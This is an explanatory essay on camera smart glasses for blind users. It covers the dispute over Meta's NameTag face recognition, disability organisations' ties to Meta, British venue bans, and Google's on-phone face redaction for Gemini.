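Glasses could also make it easier to aim the camera, which was the main difficulty with Facebook's phone prototype. A camera on the wearer's head points roughly where the head is turned and leaves both hands free for a cane or guide dog. Still, Steve Kelley, a vision rehabilitation therapist, wrote in a review for the American Foundation for the Blind that he often cut off the right side of his photos because the camera sits on the left.

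Blind people can already get much of what Bosworth described from Seeing AI and Envision, which weakens his argument. Meta's glasses are cheaper than glasses designed for blind users, and millions of people already own a pair. These are good reasons to want the same function on Meta's glasses, but they don't justify letting the glasses recognise anyone with a public account.

Meta promotes the glasses as an aid for disabled people by pointing to uses other than face recognition. In Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026), Donald Overton, an army veteran who lost his sight in Iraq, describes having the glasses read him restaurant menus and using them to navigate airports. Neither task requires a faceprint, so he could still do both if Meta dropped NameTag.

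### Three letters to Meta

Senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Ron Wyden wrote the first of three letters to Meta in spring 2026. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) published it on 17 March. The senators accepted that face recognition "may offer real benefits for blind and visually impaired users", but they objected to it, mainly because of Meta's record on privacy and because a wearer could scan thousands of people in a day, who would have no practical way to consent or even know.

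The senators gave Meta until 6 April to say how it would obtain consent from bystanders, whether people could have their biometric data deleted, and whether Meta would use that data to train its models. They also asked whether wearers could upload pictures of friends, relatives and colleagues to build their own collection of faces, and how Meta would verify that each of those people had agreed.

That last question also applies to Seeing AI and Envision, which leave it to the user to ask a friend's permission. If Congress imposed a legal requirement on this point, both apps might have to change.

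Two weeks later, 64 organisations opposed the plan in a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026). They argued that the plan would harm the whole public, including people who never use Meta's products. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, the federation also sent it to EssilorLuxottica, the White House, federal regulators, several state attorneys general and the leaders of congressional committees.

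On 13 April, a coalition of 75 organisations told Meta in a letter published by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) that design changes, opt-outs and "incremental safeguards" could not resolve their concerns. They feared that abusers would track down former partners, that opponents of abortion would identify everyone entering a clinic, and that immigration agents would use the glasses to pick out targets and protesters. Reporters had already documented a border agent wearing Meta's glasses during a raid in Los Angeles.

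These are serious dangers, but most of the coalition's examples involve naming strangers. A man can recognise his former wife without software, but he might use it to learn her new partner's name. The public-account option could let him do that, but a version limited to his own consenting friends would not. The coalition did not explain why this limited version would be unacceptable.

The coalition did not mention blind people, and no blindness organisation signed its letter. It asked Meta to consult "affected communities", which would surely include blind people, before deciding to add biometric identification to a consumer product. But it also demanded that Meta never release such a feature on any wearable device, which would leave little for a consultation to decide.

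### Accessibility as a "Trojan horse"

Some of the sharpest criticism came from advocates for disabled people. Ariana Aboulafia leads disability rights work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy organisation. In *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (2026), she accused Meta of using accessibility as a "Trojan horse" for a product that threatens everyone's privacy, including that of disabled people. She compared this with a Super Bowl advertisement that promoted Ring's cameras as a way to find lost puppies.

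Aboulafia accepted that some blind people find the glasses useful and that some already use face recognition in other apps. She objected that Meta had considered something much broader, and that the memo suggested helping disabled people was not the main purpose. The reported motives support her second point. But the memo is better evidence against trusting Meta than against the feature, because a company with a commercial motive can still build something blind people need.

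She also quoted the American Foundation for the Blind as calling the glasses "an accessibility tool only by coincidence". The phrase comes from Kelley's product review in the foundation's magazine, not from a policy statement. Kelley meant it partly as praise, since mass-market glasses are cheaper and more stylish than specialised ones, but he added that in many ways they did not account for the needs of people with reduced vision.

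Other critics were concerned about what Meta gains from selling to disabled people. Ashley Shew, who studies technology and disability at Virginia Tech, told Mother Jones that disabled people can look like a promising market for a product that needs buyers. They may come to rely on the glasses, while other buyers treat the glasses as a gadget, and selling to disabled people makes a company look good. Rebecca Monteleone, a disability scholar at the University of Toledo, feared that this reputation would make it harder for politicians to regulate the glasses.

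Nic Steenhout, a disabled activist who is not blind, worried in *Disability, Meta glasses, datasets, and MAiD* (2026) about what the glasses could reveal about blind wearers. He imagined someone asking the glasses to read a label, describe a bus stop and find a doorway. Thousands of such requests could show how often a person seeks help, and an insurer or a government might wrongly take requests made for convenience as signs of incapacity. He did not claim that Meta was doing this. Face recognition could add a record of whom the wearer meets to the record of those requests, if it ever left the phone.

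### Gifts, grants and sponsorship

Blindness organisations are the obvious bodies to judge whether NameTag is worth its risks, but several of them have ties to Meta.

| Organisation | Connection with Meta |
|---|---|
| Vision Ireland | In August 2026 Meta announced a gift of 15,000 pairs of glasses and funding for training |
| National Federation of the Blind | Meta was a Gold sponsor of its 2026 convention |
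| American Council of the Blind | It arranged to give Meta's glasses to blind veterans at an event on 27 July |
| Be My Eyes | Its volunteers take calls from the glasses, and it agreed to help Meta train AI models |
| Blinded Veterans Association and Lighthouse Guild | Meta names both as long-standing partners |

The Irish gift includes enough glasses for every blind and visually impaired adult the charity supports, according to Steenhout. At the American starting price of $299, they would be worth about $4.5 million. In July Meta also announced $2 million in grants to 30 organisations, including some that would teach blind people to use the glasses.

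Sponsorship by Meta does not necessarily stop members of the National Federation of the Blind from criticizing the company. At the convention Meta sponsored, they passed a resolution demanding that it stop introducing serious accessibility faults into Facebook (National Federation of the Blind, 2026). They complained that Meta had closed a simple version of the site in 2024 without adequately replacing it. The federation's sponsors' page still lists Meta (National Federation of the Blind, 2026). None of the 16 resolutions passed that day was about face recognition. Members may have had no agreed view, or they may have had more urgent problems, such as a lawsuit over disability rights.

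Be My Eyes has a closer commercial relationship with Meta. When Be My Eyes announced the agreement on AI training, Mike Buckley said Meta had "changed the game" for blind consumers by launching the Ray-Ban glasses. If he endorsed NameTag, readers would need to know about the agreement, but none of this is evidence that he supports it.

Mark Friedman, who founded the group My Tech for All and is critical of Meta's record, did not think disability organisations were "being bought out". He told Mother Jones that many of them are short of money and that those who learn how the glasses work will be better able to warn about privacy problems. Noah Currier, whose veterans' foundation has worked with Meta on the glasses for about three years, called the company's approach responsible. When asked about privacy, he said he was not very invested in what the policy should be.

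Friedman's defence is reasonable, but an organisation that works with Meta on a product learns more about how it benefits members than about how it could harm strangers. A blindness organisation's opinion on this question would be more credible if the organisation disclosed any support from Meta and its members had decided the opinion by vote.

### A version for blind users and consenting friends

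If Meta offered NameTag only to blind people, and only to recognise friends who had agreed, it could verify consent better than Seeing AI can. When a blind user wanted to save a friend's face, Meta could send a request to the friend's account. The friend could accept or refuse, and could withdraw consent later. Friends without an account would need another way to agree.

Checking that a user is blind need not require much paperwork. The American Council of the Blind asked veterans picking up glasses to prove their military service, but only to acknowledge that they were legally blind. A charity such as Vision Ireland already knows whom it supports and could vouch for them. If friends had to consent before their faces were enrolled, a sighted person who lied to get the feature could do little harm with it.

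This version would address most of the coalition's fears about stalkers, clinics and immigration agents, because the glasses would never identify someone who had not agreed to be identified. It would also give blind people what Bosworth said they wanted, though not everything they have asked for, because some people they meet regularly would refuse.

Bystanders would still have their faces scanned, and how much privacy they lose depends on what the folder for unrecognised faces stores. If the phone keeps a bystander's faceprint, a stranger has it without the bystander's consent, whether or not the stranger is blind.

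Limiting the users of face recognition would reduce the number of scans without changing what each scan does. If every pair of glasses sold in 2025 stored 100 unfamiliar faces a day, a hypothetical figure, the total would be 700 million faces a day. The 15,000 pairs promised to Vision Ireland would store 1.5 million. Meta could reduce both totals to zero by removing the folder where these faces are stored, and blind users would lose only the convenience of naming people afterwards.

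The limit on users might also be hard to maintain. Bosworth's veterans with memory problems and people who cannot recognise faces have nearly as good a claim to the feature as blind people do. Each exception would be reasonable, but together they would make it easier to argue for a general release. Critics have particular reason to fear this from Meta, whose staff had planned to give Name Tag to blind people and then to everyone. An enforceable law against naming people without their consent would protect bystanders better than a promise from the company.

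Even with such a law, a bystander could not tell from the glasses whether the wearer was blind or what the software was doing. Meta's glasses have a white light that turns on when they take a photo or video, but Aboulafia points out that it is hard to see from more than a couple of feet away, and that many blind and low-vision people cannot see it at all. A blind bystander would therefore know less about the camera than a sighted one, unless somebody told them.

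## The backlash against camera glasses, and Google's face redaction, late 2026

Most of the public anger at camera glasses in 2026 was about ordinary filming, rather than the ability to name strangers that critics of NameTag feared. Men had used Meta's glasses to record women secretly and posted the videos online. The glasses became known as "pervert glasses", and British pubs, theatres and courts began to restrict them. On 12 November Google announced that its camera glasses would hide people's faces from its AI model, Gemini. That safeguard could stop a blind wearer from learning whether a friend is smiling.

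### Secret filming and the venue bans

In January 2026, a BBC investigation found dozens of male influencers who filmed women with camera glasses. SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026) describes a 21-year-old woman one of them recorded on her lunch break. The video showed her phone number and reached 1.3 million views, and strangers began to call her.

University of Sydney researchers analysed 350 Instagram videos of "pick-up artists" approaching women. About 60% of the covert videos showed potential harassment, according to PetaPixel's *UK Venues Ban Meta Smart Glasses En Masse* (2026). Because the sample included only videos of pick-up artists, the figure doesn't measure how most wearers behave.

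British venues restricted camera glasses within days of each other in August. ATG Theatres said staff would ask people to take the glasses off. The courts of England and Wales banned the glasses and said they would confiscate them at the door. Wetherspoons, a chain of more than 800 pubs, took a milder step than some headlines suggested. It told customers to "turn off the cameras", according to LBC's *Wetherspoons bans Meta Glasses in pubs amid privacy concerns*.

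That is a small request for a sighted customer, but a blind customer who complies loses the descriptions, the menu reading and the calls to volunteers. She can use her phone's camera instead, but she then has to hold the phone up with a hand she may need for a cane or guide dog.

Cinemas have a better reason to object, because a wearer could pirate a film. But blind filmgoers mostly need help before the film starts, to find the right screen and their seat. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Glasses Cinema Crackdown Could Penalise Blind Filmgoers Alongside Pirates* suggests that cinemas could let customers declare an access need and keep recording off during the film, which would solve most of the problem.

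### What blind wearers stand to lose

Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester, wrote to the Guardian on 14 August. According to SmarterArticles' summary of his letter, most of the people who buy Meta's glasses from him have a visual impairment or a learning difficulty. He wrote that patients who had already worked out how to get into town on their own now also worried, because of the "pervert glasses" coverage, about what strangers there would think of them.

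Brassington sells the glasses and was describing one practice, so his letter can't show how many blind people feel this way. But the fear is reasonable. In August, an Otago Daily Times columnist wrote in *Glasses to brand you a pervert* that "the answer is to impose stigma", and joked that only 50 or so wearers were neither perverts nor creeps. An app called Nearby Glasses detects the glasses by their Bluetooth signal, which doesn't show whether the wearer is blind.

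Some sighted owners now avoid wearing their camera glasses in public. Engadget's *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* quotes a videographer who had not worn his pair outside his home for fear of being called a creep, and another owner who sometimes folds his up and hangs them on his shirt in crowded places. A blind wearer who did the same would lose the help she bought the glasses for. When she turns her head, she may also point the camera at a stranger without knowing that anyone is there.

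Colin Hughes has muscular dystrophy and cannot pick up a phone. On his website, Aestumanda (2026), he describes making a video call from the glasses by voice alone. He proposes that rules distinguish recording from the many functions that record nothing. Hughes is not blind, but this would help blind wearers too. Such rules would be difficult to apply, because a barman can't see which function a customer is using.

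SmarterArticles found no evidence that any of the venues had consulted a disability organisation. In October two British charities, the Royal National Institute of Blind People and Guide Dogs, warned that bans could exclude people who rely on the glasses. They asked venues to allow the glasses as a "reasonable adjustment", the term in Britain's Equality Act for a change a business must make so that disabled customers are not shut out.

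The White Hatter's *Accessibility Shouldn’t Be a Shield for Poor Technology Design & Privacy Concerns* (2026) argues, as Aboulafia did in the dispute over NameTag, that the glasses' value to blind people should not protect the manufacturers from scrutiny. This is compatible with what the charities asked for, since a pub can let a blind woman wear her glasses while Parliament investigates Meta.

### A plan to sell them only to blind people

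British ministers have not decided what to do about smart glasses. In a Commons debate in early November, the safeguarding minister, Satvir Kaur, called them a "gamechanger" for visually impaired people. She also said the government was looking at restricting their use in some settings and their sale "to certain users", according to the Guardian, as quoted in *Mixed messages on smart glasses* (Black, 2026).

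On 30 November the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party, proposed requiring buyers of camera glasses to have an official certificate of vision impairment, according to LBC's *Lib Dems call for NHS controls on smart glasses*. Faisal (2026), in *UK Urged to Limit Camera Smart Glasses to Blind Buyers Only*, adds that an assessment by an NHS low-vision professional would also be accepted, and that passing the glasses to anyone else would be an offence.

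The second route would help people who see too well to get a certificate. The plan might reduce suspicion, since strangers could eventually assume that a wearer was blind. But it would exclude Hughes and Brassington's customers with learning difficulties. It could also raise the price of the glasses by ending their mass market, and a manufacturer might not bother to sell only to blind buyers in one country.

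### How Google hides a face

Google will sell its glasses in the United States and South Korea from 10 December, so the British rules will not affect them at first. Izadi (2026), in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear*, presented face redaction as one of several protections, along with a recording light and encryption. Juston Payne, who manages the product, explained the order of events in Tom's Guide's *I asked Google how they're going to overcome the 'pervert glasses' backlash* (2026):

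1. The wearer asks Gemini about something in front of her, and the glasses send video to her phone.
2. Software on the phone redacts any faces.
3. The Gemini app receives the redacted video and sends it to Google's servers.
4. Gemini answers aloud.

Google also says that it deletes the images as soon as Gemini has processed them and does not use them for training or advertising.

This protects bystanders from having their faces sent to a company's servers, a real concern given that contractors in Kenya had reviewed intimate footage from Meta's glasses. But it does little about the covert filming that started the backlash. Biometric Update's *Google’s AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections* points out that faces remain visible in ordinary photos and videos. A man who wants to post a video of a woman can still record her for up to 90 seconds. Google relies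 on the recording light to stop him, and designed the camera to shut off if he covers the light.

The redaction affects people who ask the AI questions, and blind people have more reason than most to ask about faces. A blind wearer may be able to avoid it by taking an ordinary photo and opening it in Be My AI on her phone, but that takes several extra steps, and her friend's expression may have changed before she hears the description.

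Google's rules for apps are even stricter. Help Net Security's *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* reports that Google Play bans apps from using the glasses' camera to identify people by their faces in real time. Biometric Update describes a broader ban on facial recognition. Neither article mentions an exception for friends who have agreed to be identified, so developers probably could not offer enrolled-face recognition on these glasses, although Seeing AI and Envision have offered it on phones for years.

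It is less clear how Google would stop an app that broke the rule. Developers can access the camera with the wearer's permission, and Biometric Update found nothing in Google's documentation showing that the operating system would prevent an approved app from analysing faces. Honest developers of accessibility apps will obey the ban anyway, but a stalker could try to install an app from outside the store.

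### Guided Vision and a friend's smile

The same glasses offer Guided Vision, the mode for blind users that Google launched on Android phones in October. Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026) lists the tasks Google had in mind: reading small print, finding objects, matching colours and patterns, exploring rooms, and talking in several languages. None of them involves describing people, which suggests that faces were not a priority, though it does not prove that Guided Vision refuses to describe them.

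Google trained the mode on tens of thousands of hours of work by Aira's interpreters, and Aira's specialists helped set its safety limits, according to Digital Trends' *Guided Vision brings Gemini real-time visual assistance for accessibility*. Google tells users not to rely on the mode for navigation or detecting obstacles.

Google does not appear to have said whether Guided Vision is exempt from the redaction on the glasses. ETV Bharat describes both features in the same article but mentions no exemption, and neither do Biometric Update and Help Net Security. The reports describe redaction on the glasses, so Guided Vision on a phone may describe a face that the glasses would hide.

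It is also unclear who counts as a bystander. Engadget's *Google really needs you to know it cares about smart glasses privacy* quotes Google as saying that the glasses redact "bystanders' faces", which in everyday English would not include a friend across the table or the wearer. Payne simply said "we redact faces". El Balad's *سر مفاجئ في نظارات جوجل الذكية الجديدة.. ممنوعة من رؤية هذا الشيء*, an Egyptian news report that relies on the technology site PhoneArena, says that the software also blurs the wearer's face in a mirror.

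That is second-hand, but it fits how such software would have to work. To leave a friend's face visible, the phone would have to recognise the friend, which means storing a faceprint. Hiding every face is much simpler. If Google has done this, a blind woman could not use her glasses to check her own makeup, even though nobody else's privacy is at stake.

Suppose the wearer asks whether her friend looks pleased. If the redaction works and applies to the friend, Gemini cannot detect a smile. It could still describe a thumbs-up or a coat, but it may not pick up the friend's laugh, because Google points the microphones at the wearer's voice. Gemini might answer that the face is hidden or, worse, guess the friend's mood from the scene.

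Aira may offer a way around the redaction. The glasses let a blind wearer stream the camera view to one of Aira's trained interpreters, and Biometric Update found nothing to establish that the redaction applies to other companies' apps. If it does not, the interpreter, a stranger in a call centre, could see a face that Google hides from its own software and tell the wearer that the person is smiling.

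### Redaction compared with refusal

A model trained to refuse still receives the face, and someone may find a way around the refusal. Redaction removes that risk for every face it detects, and also protects bystanders if someone later breaks into the company's servers.

The protection depends on how often the software misses a face, and in a live conversation it must hide the face in every image. If it missed a hypothetical 2% of the time, and the misses were independent, the chance that at least one of 60 images would show the face is about 70%. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 6%. These figures are only a rough guide because real misses would cluster, for example when somebody turns sideways. Meta's experience is a reason for caution, since workers told Swedish journalists that its face-blurring often failed, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Eyes wide open*.

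Redaction disadvantages blind users because it applies regardless of who is asking or why. A contract or an app's instructions can relax a model's refusals, but neither can restore a face that was removed before the image reached the model. Google could switch off redaction for Guided Vision in a future update, but that would only affect later images, so a woman who wanted to know how her friend looked a minute ago still couldn't find out.

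Google could hide faces while withholding much less information from blind users. Before hiding a face, the phone could describe it in a few words, such as "smiling, eyes closed", and send Gemini the description with the redacted picture. The image of the face would stay on the phone, and the blind wearer would learn roughly what a sighted person across the table can see. A small model running on the phone would make more mistakes than Gemini, so it should be able to mark descriptions as uncertain. Nothing suggests that Google plans this.

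### The blurring of 2023 and the redaction of 2026

Google's redaction resembles the blurring that Be My AI's testers encountered in 2023, but with two important differences.

| | Be My AI, summer 2023 | Google's glasses, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Where software hides the face | Probably on a server, before the model receives the photo | On the wearer's phone |
| Who receives the original face | Probably a company's server | Only the glasses and the phone |
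| Notice beforehand | None that testers reported | A public announcement four weeks before sale |
| Notice in the answer | The app told some testers that it had obscured faces | Not known |

Moving the work to the phone is clearly better for bystanders. The advance notice is better for blind users because they can decide not to buy the glasses, whereas the testers of 2023 lost descriptions they had come to depend on. But a buyer who wants faces described has few alternatives, since Meta now says its glasses blur faces too.

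Telling users in the answer that a face has been redacted matters more from day to day than an announcement. An announcement in November will not help a wearer in March who hears only her friend's jacket described and assumes that the face was unremarkable.

### What anyone has tested

Five days before the glasses go on sale, most of what is known about them comes from Google.

| Feature | Google's stated design | What reporters described from demonstrations | Independent tests |
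|---|---|---|---|
| Face redaction | The phone hides faces before Gemini gets the video | Nothing | None published |
| Recording light | The camera stops if someone covers the light | A bright light that pulses during video | None published |
| Guided Vision | Describes the scene and helps aim the camera | Nothing about its use on the glasses | Aira's testers tried it before the phone launch; no published error rate |
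| Ban on facial identification | Google Play forbids it | Nothing | None published |

A reporter for Tom's Guide used the glasses to mix a cocktail, translate a conversation and get directions around New York. He sometimes had to tell Gemini explicitly to use the camera, a step Google intended as a safeguard. Help Net Security advises testing the redaction before allowing the glasses into a room with sensitive material on display.

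Blind users could test the face redaction as easily as security staff could. A wearer could ask Guided Vision whether a friend is smiling, first through the glasses and then through her phone, and then ask about her own face in a mirror. If she repeated the questions through Aira, she would also learn whether the redaction applies in other companies' apps.
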